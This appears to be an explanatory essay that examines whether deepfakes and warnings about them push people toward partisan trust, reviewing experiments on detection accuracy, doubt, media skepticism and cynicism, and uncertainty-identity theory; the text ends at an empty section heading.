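# Do deepfakes push people to trust only their own side?

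## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is a synthetic recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, trace the word to people who used machine learning to put celebrities' faces into sex videos. Deepfakes have since spread to politics. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, released an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, talked about God and biological sex. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that Talarico had made similar remarks, but that the advertisement changed some of his wording and dropped some of the context.

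Early deepfakes took work to make. Chesney and Citron describe a method that pairs two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. A generator produces a sample, a discriminator judges how well it passes for the real thing, and the generator uses that judgment to improve its next attempt. A New York Times reporter who tried an early face-swapping program fed it 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic result. Five years later, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) wrote in *The Liar's Dividend* that people with no special skill were making convincing fakes quickly and cheaply.

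Recordings matter in politics partly because they settle disputes that would otherwise come down to one person's word against another's. The philosopher Regina Rini calls them "epistemic backstops" for what people tell each other, and fears that deepfakes will stop them from serving this purpose. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues that some fake videos need not discredit the rest, and that recordings are not the only backstop. If he is right, people who stop trusting video can still check claims in other ways, so there is less reason to worry about deepfakes.

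### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron pointed out that deepfakes also help people who don't make them. They coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. They reasoned that as the public learns that software can forge video and audio, it becomes more willing to doubt any recording, and a person caught on a genuine one can exploit that doubt. The dividend therefore grows as campaigns warning people about deepfakes succeed.

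In September 2025, for example, a video showed someone throwing black bags out of a White House window, and officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Hours later a Fox News correspondent played it for President Trump, who called it "probably AI-generated" and added that if something really bad happens, "just blame AI" (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags*). He could deny it without anyone forging anything. But a false denial is an attempt at the dividend, which exists only if the denial wins belief or support.

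### From doubt to party

Writers who agree that deepfakes breed doubt disagree about where the doubt leads. Chesney and Citron expected power to flow to whoever has the most prominent voice, which favours authoritarian leaders. William Galston drew the partisan conclusion in Brookings' *Is seeing still believing?* (2020): voters would be "more likely than ever before to remain within their partisan bubbles", believing only the politicians and media figures who share their politics. A more recent version, *What happens when seeing is no longer believing?* (2025), joins realistic fakes to selective exposure, the habit of choosing content one already agrees with. Galston offered a forecast, with no experiment behind it. To test it one has to break it into steps:

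1. People meet synthetic media, or hear about them.
2. They come to doubt content, meaning that they do not know whether a particular recording or report is true.
3. The doubt strengthens their attachment to a group, such as a party, or makes them rely more on group cues.
4. Supporters of different parties who look at the same evidence judge it further apart than they did before.

A group cue is information about a source's or target's group membership that people use as a shortcut for deciding what to believe. "Retreat to in-group trust" means that doubt about content causes people to rely more on these cues.

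The words "or hear about them" matter more than they seem to. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons in spotting AI-made news, notes that people meet misinformation online less often than most assume, while public concern about it is fairly high. So warnings and news stories may cause more doubt than the fakes do, and a researcher who counts only encounters with fakes will miss that doubt.

Attachment to a group is also different from reliance on group cues, and the two need different evidence. Group identification is the strength of a person's sense of belonging to a group. Uncertainty-identity theory, from social psychology, links identification to self-uncertainty, which means feeling unsure about who one is, how to behave or where one belongs. The theory gives most weight to groups with high entitativity, meaning those that seem a single, clearly bounded unit. People can doubt that a clip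 of a senator is genuine without doubting who they themselves are. The attachment version of the claim therefore also requires doubt about the clip to lead to doubt about oneself.

The cue version doesn't need that step, because a viewer who cannot tell whether a clip is real can still see who posted it and whom it hurts. But party is one shortcut among several, so doubt may make people want a shortcut without leading them to choose party. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) lists group membership, likes and shares, and ratings from institutions or AI systems as things readers use to judge a headline. In its experiment with 1,000 people, credibility scores from an AI system moderated partisan bias more than likes and shares did.

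A politician can also supply the group cue in a denial. Schiff and colleagues separate two kinds. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered images of police violence in Catalonia by mentioning old fake photos and asking for patience. If this kind of denial works, it does so by making everybody less sure. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called tapes of his derogatory remarks phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King. His supporters could decide what to think without any view about audio forgery in general, because he had told them which side the tapes came from. Schiff and colleagues expected the first kind to work best on people in the political middle, and the second to work best on co-partisans, people who support the same party as the politician. Out-partisans, who support the opposing party, should be the least willing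 to reward it. If so, judgments can split by party after a denial even though no one's doubt about content has changed.

### Why a gap between parties proves little

We would expect Republicans and Democrats to trust different outlets, and to disagree about whether a tape is genuine, with or without deepfakes, so a poll that finds this is not good evidence for the claim. Galston himself wrote that the media had already divided along party lines. Schiff and colleagues rely on research about motivated reasoning, the habit of reasoning toward the conclusion one would like, that dates from 2006, more than a decade before the word "deepfake" appeared. Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes would give motivated reasoners a "convenient excuse". That is a modest role, because an excuse can change what people say about a tape without changing what they would have concluded. A partisan gap that widens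 over the years is no better as evidence, because polarization was growing for other reasons.

Not every mistake about a recording comes from loyalty. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, contrasts motivated reasoning with another account, in which people fall for false news because they reflect too little, whatever their ideology or party.

The claim requires evidence that doubt caused a change, and the usual way to get it is a randomized experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, both in traits like age and politics and in traits nobody thought to measure. A later difference that chance alone would seldom produce (a "statistically significant" one) can therefore be attributed to the treatment.

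Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran such an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short picture quiz. The treatment group was asked which images AI had generated and got 28% of the answers right. The control group was asked in which countries photographs were taken and got 88% right. The treatment quiz was meant to teach people how hard fakes are to spot, and it raised their concern about disinformation by 0.223 points on a scale from 0 to 6, relative to the control group.

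Whether 0.223 points is a lot depends on how much readers' answers vary anyway. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, was 0.729 points, so the effect was 0.223 / 0.729, or about 0.31 standard deviations. This division lets us compare studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 moves the average person from the middle of the control group to above about 62% of it. Schiff and colleagues follow a convention in which 0.1 is small and 0.2 is medium.

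### Where else doubt can lead

The German readers responded to worry by trusting news outlets less, but they did not give up on the news. Their trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations in the July 2026 presentation and by 0.1 in Campante and colleagues' 2025 working paper. They also trusted the Süddeutsche Zeitung less, yet they visited its pages 2.5% more than the control group did over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions over five months. Campante and colleagues suggest that relative quality explains this. Suppose AI adds noise Δ to what every outlet reports, but an outlet that checks its pictures lets through only a fraction α of it. Readers trust that outlet a little less than before but have more reason to choose it, because the other outlets have worsened more.

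In this rival to the partisan explanation, doubt sends people to an established news brand. The sample already favored the newspaper, though. About 94% of the quiz-takers subscribed, and the control group rated its trustworthiness at 2.91 out of 3. Campante and colleagues list the role of partisanship as their next study. Until someone does that study, we can't tell from the traffic figures whether readers turn to a newspaper because it checks its facts or because it feels like their side's paper.

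Doubt can also make people more careful. Prajod (2026, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*) found that readers checked sources more often when a news article disclosed, even in one line, that AI had helped write it. However, the study had 40 participants and used written news, and a disclosure is a much milder prompt than suspecting that a video is forged.

Deepfakes can instead make people cynical. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This tendency to call everything fake, known as general suspicion, lowers belief in true and false items alike. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, writing in Good Authority, sketched a spiral from uncertainty to distrust to cynicism, and then to carelessness about what people share. Other people may disengage. Dmytro Iarovyi, who studies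 disinformation at the Kyiv School of Economics, said in Mother Jones's *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) that a main purpose of modern disinformation is to exhaust people into passivity, more than to persuade them.

These outcomes are easy to confuse if a study measures too little. Imagine one that shows people genuine clips that embarrass a politician, mixed with fake clips, after warning half of them about deepfakes. With made-up percentages, the possible results look like this:

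| What the warning does | Co-partisans who believe the genuine clips | Out-partisans who believe them | People who believe the fake clips | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as no warning) | 60% | 80% | 40% | |
| Retreat to in-group trust | 45% | 80% | 40% | Judgments depend more on who posted the clip |
| General suspicion | 45% | 65% | 25% | Trust falls for every outlet |
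| Careful checking | 70% | 85% | 25% | More people open the original source |
| Turning to established outlets | 70% | 85% | 25% | Supporters of both parties visit the same outlets more |
| Avoiding news | 60% | 80% | 40% | Fewer people watch or share; more answer "don't know" |

A researcher who tested only co-partisans would see belief drop from 60% to 45% and could not tell retreat from general suspicion. A researcher who tested only fake clips would see belief drop from 40% to 25% and might conclude that the warning helped people spot fakes, when it had only made them more suspicious of everything. Measuring discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones, avoids the second mistake. With equal numbers of co-partisans and out-partisans, discernment is 70 − 40 = 30 points without a warning, still 30 under general suspicion, and more than 50 when people check carefully.

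The test for retreat is whether the gap between the parties grows. The gap is 20 points before any warning and 35 points after it. The first 20 points are the old partisan gap, so they aren't evidence of retreat. Statisticians call the 15-point increase an interaction, because the treatment affects the groups differently. Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect, so a small study that finds none is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

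### Mediation

Even a clear interaction would not show whether doubt caused the effect. Mediation analysis tries to answer this by estimating how much the treatment changes the middle step (here, doubt) and how much the middle step changes the outcome, then multiplying the two. If a warning raises doubt by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of doubt raises reliance on group cues by 0.2, then the effect through doubt is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. That would be small even though both links are of respectable size, and each further link in the chain would shrink it again.

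People were randomly assigned to get the warning but not to become doubtful, so the link between doubt and reliance on party is only a correlation. Vaccari and Chadwick showed randomly chosen groups different cuts of a deepfake and found that viewers who were unsure about it also trusted news on social media less, but a wary temperament could cause both. The assumed middle step can also be wrong. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained support by falsely denying written reports of a scandal, without consistently lowering belief in the scandal. A better test changes the doubt directly, for instance by telling a randomly chosen half of the doubtful viewers whether the clip is genuine, and then checks whether their reliance on party falls.

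## Measuring whether synthetic media make people unsure

Before researchers can show that doubt pushes people toward their party, they have to measure whether synthetic media cause doubt. Counting mistakes doesn't measure this, because someone who takes a fake for a genuine clip may feel no doubt, and someone who correctly calls it fake may have been guessing.

### Ways to ask

The easiest method is to offer "don't know" as an answer. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, offered their 87 viewers only "real" and "AI-generated", so viewers who had no idea had to guess, and the data don't distinguish those guesses from firm judgments. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) could also answer "Uncertain", but did so in only 5.3% of judgments of real videos. About a quarter of the 632 participants in *Impact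 of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) chose "unsure", the midpoint of a five-point scale.

The tasks differed a lot. The reviewers knew their task was to tell real footage from generated footage, and they could call up 16 still frames from each clip. Participants in the election study saw a single video and learned only afterwards that it might have been a deepfake. So a rate of "don't know" answers means little on its own. It becomes useful when it can be compared between two randomly chosen groups that answered the same question in the same setting.

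An average near the middle of a scale does not by itself show that people are unsure. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), participants rated a genuine clip of a politician from 1 (not technically manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated). An average of 4 could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half are sure the clip is real and half are sure it is fake. The spread of the answers helps to show which. One group's ratings averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of 1.46. If half the group had answered 1 and the other half 7, the standard deviation would have been about 3, so many people must have answered somewhere in the middle.

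A confidence rating gives more detail than a "don't know". In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 American adults classify videos as AI-generated or human-made and rate their confidence in each judgment from 0% to 100%. A pure guess between two answers is right half the time, so someone who is completely unsure should answer 50%. Some people answered 0%, which taken literally means they were certain they were wrong.

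Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, combined the two methods. They showed 658 Dutch adults four captioned news images, two of them AI-generated, and asked whether each was real and how certain they were, from 0 to 100. They counted "do not know" as a certainty of 0, so someone who was 100, 80 and 60 certain about three images and answered "do not know" to the fourth got an average of 60. This choice matters because 341 of the 658 gave that answer at least once. They got the same result when they repeated the analysis without those 341 people, but this is a limited check because people answered after the experimental treatment, and excluding some of them based on their answers can make the groups less comparable.

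Some researchers ask viewers how credible a video is and treat low ratings as a sign of doubt. But poor picture quality alone can lower those ratings. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that people rated the message of a genuine lecture about viruses as less credible when the video had a ghosting filter. They also asked people directly whether someone had digitally altered the video, with "I don't know" as an option, which is a closer measure of doubt about content.

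### The first experiment

Vaccari and Chadwick published the first experiment on political deepfakes in 2020. They used a video that BuzzFeed had released in April 2018, in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls President Trump a "dipshit" before a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice. They recruited 2,005 British adults through a polling company and randomly assigned each to watch one of three versions. The first was a 4-second clip of the insult alone. The second was a 26-second clip that opened with the fake Obama saying that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything, and ended on the insult. The third was the full 70-second video, including the reveal. They then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump a dipshit.

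| What people watched | Number of people | "Yes" | "I don't know" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second cut | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second cut | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with the reveal | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The deceptive cuts fooled no more people than the full video did, but they increased the share of people who were unsure by 7.6 and 9.4 percentage points. Both increases were statistically significant.

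Surprisingly, 16.9% of the people who had watched the reveal still answered "yes", perhaps partly because of the wording. Vaccari and Chadwick included "ever" in the question so that people would say what they believed instead of recalling the clip. But a careful viewer might be certain that the video was fake and still not know what Obama has called Trump in private. The question measures doubt about an event, which can differ from doubt about a recording. They replied that this would raise the number of "don't know" answers equally in all three groups, so it wouldn't affect the comparison. That seems right, unless the reveal also changed how people understood the question.

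A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group that watched an unrelated video or none at all, so we can't tell how many Britons would have said "I don't know" anyway. If the figure is about 36%, the deceptive cuts had no effect, and the full video, which ends with a warning about deepfakes, made people more certain. If it is about 27%, the deceptive cuts created the doubt. Vaccari and Chadwick accept both descriptions, since their hypotheses were about the difference between the cuts, but only the second would mean that deepfakes make the public less sure than it would otherwise be.

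They then estimated whether doubt lowered trust, using the kind of mediation analysis described above. Seeing a deceptive cut raised the chance of answering "I don't know" by 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. People who gave that answer scored 0.175 lower on trust in news on social media than people who didn't, after adjustment for how much they had trusted it before the video. The effect through doubt is the product:

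0.085 × −0.175 = −0.015 (after rounding)

The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.026 to −0.007, so the estimate is clearly below zero, but it is tiny. After the videos, average trust in the three groups was 0.673, 0.711 and 0.707, with no significant differences. The link between doubt and trust is still only a correlation, though Vaccari and Chadwick found that people who trusted social media news less beforehand were no more likely to end up unsure, which rules out one simple objection.

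### How well people can tell now

The BuzzFeed video relied on a comedian's impression of Obama. Software can now clone the voice and generate the whole scene, so the 2018 results may not apply to today's fakes. In November 2025 Xue and colleagues showed each participant 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, where chance would give 50%. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers classified 60% correctly and did worse on nature scenes, which they often took for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is slightly more pessimistic, stating that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes.

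People seem to judge clips better when they recognize the person in them. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, tested 195 adults, most in their twenties, on clips of public figures. Participants judged 76% of the clips correctly. In roughly three quarters of their judgments, they said they drew on what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew about the person or event.

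People also struggle to recognize AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes tests by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The largest listening study so far, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), is an online game in which 1,768 players judged 35,532 clips.

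A single accuracy figure hides the difference between missing fakes and rejecting genuine recordings, so it helps to see them separately:

| Study | Material | Genuine items judged genuine | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goh | Public figures speaking | 79% | 72% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis footage | 71.9% | 60.3% |
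| Müller and Choong | Speech, audio only | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| Amacher and colleagues | One political video each, "unsure" allowed | about 54% | 16.4% |

Müller and Choong compared results from their game with those from a 2021 version. Players' accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. A test using only fakes would have shown little change. They call this a "skepticism shift" and say that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

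Between 2021 and 2026, listeners probably became both more suspicious of voice clips and less able to tell fake ones from genuine ones. Suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes. Signal detection theory, which Xue and colleagues also use, separates the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity, written d′) from the tendency to lean toward one answer. To calculate d′, one converts the share of fakes called fake and the share of genuine clips called fake into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. This gives 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21 for 2021 and 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92 for 2026, where zero would mean guessing. If listeners had kept their 2021 sensitivity and only grown as suspicious of genuine clips as they were in 2026, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. The drop in sensitivity fits the finding that the newest commercial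 voices fooled them most often.

The comparison between 2021 and 2026 also has weaknesses. Players chose to take part, and Müller and Choong could not tell who had played in both years. Some of the genuine clips used in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and those clips may be harder to recognize as real.

The lowest figure in the table, 16.4%, comes from the study at Utah Valley University. Amacher and colleagues asked people how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, showed them one real or AI-generated video arguing for or against it, and then asked whether it was a deepfake. According to the paper, 58.7% judged the deepfakes real, which leaves about 25% who were unsure. The university's press release, *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), reports that between 15% and 19% of each party's supporters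 identified the deepfakes, so someone who read only the release might assume that the other four fifths believed them.

The paper also gives totals across both kinds of video: 56.5% of participants said "real" and 19.3% said "deepfake". If half the participants saw a real video, about 22% of them called it a deepfake, compared with 16.4% of those who saw a deepfake. That gap could easily be chance, but these viewers couldn't tell the two kinds of video apart, and about as many were unsure about the real ones (24%) as about the fakes (25%).

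Viewers have no reason to hesitate over a fake that looks genuine, and the confidence ratings fit this. Chen and Goh's participants rated their confidence at 3.57 out of 5 for real videos and 3.56 for deepfakes, although they were right less often about the deepfakes. Chen and Goh also computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. It was 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos, so confidence was a worse guide to accuracy when the video was fake. Xue and colleagues' participants were better calibrated as a group. They predicted they would get 62% right and did, but they overestimated their rank against other people by 12.8 percentile points.

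Amacher and colleagues conclude that the viewers most certain of their judgment were the most likely to be wrong. Among those who were very or extremely confident about a synthetic video, 58% were wrong and 16% were right. The split was almost the same among everyone who watched a synthetic video, so at least for these two confidence levels combined, high confidence did not predict whether viewers were right or wrong.

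### Seeing fakes and hearing about them

If people can't spot fakes unaided, their doubt has to come from something else, such as a label, a news story or a friend's warning. It is therefore important to distinguish actual exposure, the fakes a person has seen, from perceived exposure, the fakes the person thinks they have seen. Experimenters control actual exposure, while researchers using surveys can usually ask only about perceived exposure.

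People can count the deepfakes they have seen only if they recognize them, and most people are bad at that. Suppose someone scrolls past 100 clips, of which 5 are AI-generated, and judges them as accurately as the reviewers in the crisis-footage study. They would catch about 3 of the 5 fakes (5 × 0.603) and mistake about 22 of the 95 genuine clips for fakes (95 × 0.228). They would then report having seen 25 fakes, 22 of which were real. Ordinary scrollers are less watchful than those reviewers and would flag fewer clips, but the error would be in the same direction. When genuine footage is much more common than fakes, a count of perceived deepfakes mostly measures how suspicious the person is.

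Ahmed (2023), in *Navigating the maze*, found that Americans who reported more exposure to deepfakes, and more concern about them, were also more skeptical of news on social media. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) links perceived exposure to media cynicism, on the reasoning that deepfakes shake people's sense of reality. That may be right, but a cynic is also more likely to remember a genuine clip as a deepfake, which would produce the same link even if no deepfakes were involved. Surveys that ask people how many deepfakes they have seen cannot separate the two explanations, but experiments that show randomly chosen people a known number of deepfakes can.

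Real exposure to deepfakes doesn't always lead to doubt. *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), a news release about a paper in the Journal of Broadcasting & Electronic Media, describes a study of four deepfakes in eight countries. People who had already come across one of them were more likely to believe its claim. Familiarity may have made the claims feel truer, but people who believed a deepfake may also have been more likely to remember it.

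In June 2023, Dobber and colleagues tested the effect of hearing about fakes by randomly assigning each participant one of six news articles. One was about older workers. The other five were about generative AI, and their tone was neutral, hopeful, reassuring, worried about losses or alarmed. Earlier experiments had found that warnings about deception lower belief in real videos as well as manipulated ones. Dobber and colleagues expected that the worried and alarmed articles would make readers unsure of what was true, and that readers would then turn to journalism because journalists check facts.

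Readers of the two gloomy articles were no less certain about the four news images than readers of the article on older workers, and they had no greater intention of using journalistic sources. But they trusted journalism less, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale after the alarmed article and 0.35 after the one about losses. These differences are about 0.37 and 0.29 standard deviations (SD = 1.20).

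Taken at face value, this result counts against the claim that doubt about content drives people's trust, because trust fell while measured doubt did not change. But four images are a narrow test, and someone can become uneasy about the news in general without becoming less sure about a photograph of a teachers' protest. Each group also had only about 110 people, so the study could have missed a modest rise in doubt. The evidence that trust fell is somewhat weak too. Dobber and colleagues compared five articles with the control on three scales (trust, skepticism and cynicism), making 15 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 significant results on average. They found two, both for the gloomy articles and both in the same direction, so chance is a possible explanation but not the most likely one.

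Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, looked at whether a deepfake makes people doubt honest news too. They use "deepfake salience" to mean how plausible the deepfakes on a platform are, together with anything the platform does to point them out, such as labels. In an online experiment, people found news from reliable sources more credible than other news and shared it more. That advantage shrank when a highly plausible deepfake was present, and shrank further when the deepfake carried a label. The labels did not reduce engagement with the deepfake itself, so if these results hold up, labelling can make reliable news less credible without limiting the deepfake. Credibility and sharing don't directly measure doubt, though. People may share less news because they are unsure of it, or because a labelled fake has made them wary of looking foolish.

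Being told that a particular video is fake does not seem to hurt trust in the media straight away. Grohmann and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read either an apology or a politician's false claim that a genuine video was a deepfake. The two groups trusted the media about equally. Across both groups, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was only −0.20, which means that what someone thought of the video accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Distrust may well cause the suspicion, since people who distrust the media have more reason to suspect a clip that the media might show them.

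### Caution or cynicism

A fall in trust isn't bad in itself, because people ought to trust what circulates online somewhat less if more of it is fake. Vaccari and Chadwick raised this possibility about their own result. The unsure viewers might have become cynical or more careful, and a single question about trust in social media news can't distinguish the two.

Researchers who study attitudes to journalism similarly distinguish media skepticism from media cynicism. A skeptic thinks journalists can get things wrong and wants to check, while a cynic thinks they are lying on purpose. Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues (2021) built separate scales for the two and found that cynicism was associated with lower trust in the media and skepticism with higher trust. Dobber and colleagues used versions of those scales and found that their gloomy articles lowered general trust but changed neither skepticism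 nor cynicism. Readers apparently came to think less of journalism without deciding that it was corrupt.

*Two Forms of Media Distrust* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure skepticism and cynicism separately. The researchers surveyed 739 Germans before the 2021 federal election and, with their consent, logged the websites they visited for about ten weeks. They measured skepticism by asking whether people try to consult other sources when they follow a report, and cynicism by asking, among other things, whether the media "systematically lie to German society". Skeptics visited more political news than other people, from more outlets, and spread their attention more evenly. Cynics visited less and avoided established outlets in particular. Both visited hyperpartisan sites somewhat more than others did, although such sites made up only 2.5% of all political news visits. An ordinary measure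 of distrust predicted almost none of this behavior, presumably because skeptics and cynics both score as distrustful but behave in opposite ways.

*Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust* (Tsfati and Barnoy, 2025) found that cynics and people who trust the media automatically judge the media along partisan lines, while skeptics' judgments are independent of their political ideology. If synthetic media make people skeptical, then, there is little reason to expect them to trust only their own side, but there is more if they become cynical. Both studies describe kinds of people, though, and neither can show whether seeing deepfakes turns one kind into the other. In the German data, people's scores stayed fairly stable over the campaign, which suggests that a single video is unlikely to cause such a change.

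The two studies also disagree about how the attitudes are related. Tsfati and Barnoy place them on a single scale, running from automatic rejection through skepticism to automatic trust. They object that separate scales allow a person to be both a skeptic and a cynic, which they consider illogical. *Two Forms of Media Distrust* reports that the two attitudes were positively correlated in Germany, at between 0.44 and 0.47. This combination can make sense, because a person who believes that the media lie may well agree that one should "critically scrutinize" their reports, and mean that one should read other sources instead. The skepticism questions also rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, and cynics may describe theirs as flatteringly as anyone else.

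Behavior is less prone to flattering distortion than self-reports. A cautious person should accept genuine clips, check sources, and be willing to move from "don't know" to an answer when new evidence arrives, while a cynic should reject stories faster. The German newspaper readers in Campante and colleagues' experiment look more cautious than cynical, since they kept visiting a newspaper they had come to trust slightly less, though most already subscribed to it.

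## Testing whether doubt strengthens attachment to a group

One possible basis for the claim that doubt ties people more closely to their party is uncertainty-identity theory, which the social psychologist Michael Hogg introduced in 2000. He and others have tested the theory in dozens of studies, a few of them with supporters of political parties. In most of these studies, people doubted themselves, their group or their answers to a puzzle. It is harder to tell whether the results also apply to doubt about a video.

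### How the theory works

Hogg's *Uncertainty, Identity, and Extremism* (2014) starts from the idea that people dislike not knowing how to behave or how others will behave, because it stops them from planning. Resolving uncertainty takes mental effort, so they work only on the uncertainties that matter to them, which are mainly those that concern the self.

Identifying with a group can quickly resolve a person's uncertainty about herself. People carry a rough picture of a group's typical member, which Hogg calls a prototype, with the attitudes and habits that members share and outsiders lack. Someone who thinks of herself as a member applies the prototype to herself to work out who she is, what she should think and how others are likely to treat her. Other members keep confirming her conclusions by agreeing with her.

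A group high in entitativity, meaning one with sharp boundaries, common goals and members who resemble each other, gives people a clearer sense of who they are than a loose group does. The theory therefore predicts that self-uncertain people will attach themselves more strongly to tight groups and may pull away from loose ones.

Hogg uses the same reasoning to explain extremism. He describes an experiment in which students who felt uncertain about themselves identified more strongly with an extremist student group and supported more radical protest. In another study, employees who usually preferred a less autocratic leader preferred a more autocratic one when they were unsure of themselves.

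Hogg (2024), in *Uncertainty, Group Identification and Intergroup Behavior*, adds that people's reaction to uncertainty may depend on whether they feel able to resolve it. Those who do may enjoy the challenge, while those who don't may feel threatened and retreat into what he calls "polarized identity echo chambers". If this applies to recordings, a viewer who knows how to check a clip has less reason to retreat than one who doesn't. But Hogg notes that nobody had yet directly tested how self-uncertainty and people's resources combine.

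### Making people unsure in the laboratory

Many of the early tests used "minimal groups". Researchers sort people on some trivial basis and ask them to divide points between members of their own group and the other group. People tend to favor their own group, although only a label connects them to it. Mullin and Hogg (1998) proposed in *Dimensions of subjective uncertainty in social identification and minimal intergroup discrimination* that the experiment itself leaves people so unsure that they use the label to work out who they are.

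Mullin and Hogg tested this by varying whether people belonged to a group, how uncertain the task was, and how uncertain the situation was, which made eight combinations. People who had a group and faced either an uncertain task or an uncertain situation identified more with their group, and discriminated more in its favor, than the others did. Mullin and Hogg also found some evidence that identifying with the group reduced people's uncertainty. They found only partial support for the idea that uncertainty led to discrimination by making people identify more with their group.

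Hogg describes experiments of this kind in which some participants said what was happening in ambiguous pictures while others did the same with clear ones. In other experiments, participants estimated how many objects a picture contained, when there were either very few or so many that they could only guess. These tasks are a little like deciding whether a video is real, because people had to judge an image without enough information.

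Later researchers tried to make people uncertain about themselves directly. *Perceived Polarization* (Sherman, Hogg and Maitner, 2009) describes the usual procedure, in which people list the three things in their life they feel most uncertain about or, in the comparison group, most certain about. In a pilot test with 129 students, those who listed uncertainties rated their uncertainty about the future at 6.15 out of 9, and those who listed certainties rated it at 4.83. A third group, which listed nothing, averaged 5.44, so roughly half of the 1.32-point difference comes from the certainty group feeling surer than usual. An experiment that compares only the two listing groups will therefore overstate the effect of uncertainty relative to people's ordinary state of mind.

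Hogg, Sherman and colleagues (2007) used this kind of prompt in two experiments, reported in *Uncertainty, entitativity, and group identification*. In a field experiment with 114 people, they measured how much participants saw their own political party as a single unit. In a laboratory experiment with 89 people, they put participants into new groups and controlled how unit-like the groups seemed. In both, people identified most strongly with their group when they were unsure of themselves and the group seemed highly unit-like.

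Hohman, Hogg and Bligh (2010), in *Identity and Intergroup Leadership*, ran the most political of these experiments. They asked 125 students for their party affiliation and gave them a speech by George W. Bush, who was president at the time of the study. Half were told to focus on the parts that made them feel uncertain, and half on the parts that made them feel certain. Students who focused on uncertainty identified more strongly with their party, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Identification with the nation also fell among Democrats but did not change among Republicans, probably, Hohman and colleagues suggest, because Republicans' was already very strong.

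This is close to what Galston predicted, since the Democrats moved away from a group they shared with Republicans and toward their own party. But the instruction probably did more than create uncertainty, because a Democrat who searches a Bush speech for worrying passages is also collecting reasons to be a Democrat. That explanation works less well for the Republicans, whose attachment to their party rose too.

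Stronger attachment to a party need not mean seeing a wider gap between the two parties. Sherman and colleagues used the listing prompt on 60 California voters and asked where each party stood on abortion, affirmative action and the war in Iraq. Self-uncertain voters placed the parties no further apart than the others did. However, the uncertain voters who saw their own party as a tighter unit also saw a larger gap between the parties, while the two perceptions were unrelated among the certain voters. On average, the 60 voters rated their party 5.68 out of 9 for how much of a group it was, only a little above the middle of the scale.

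### Doubt about one's own opinions

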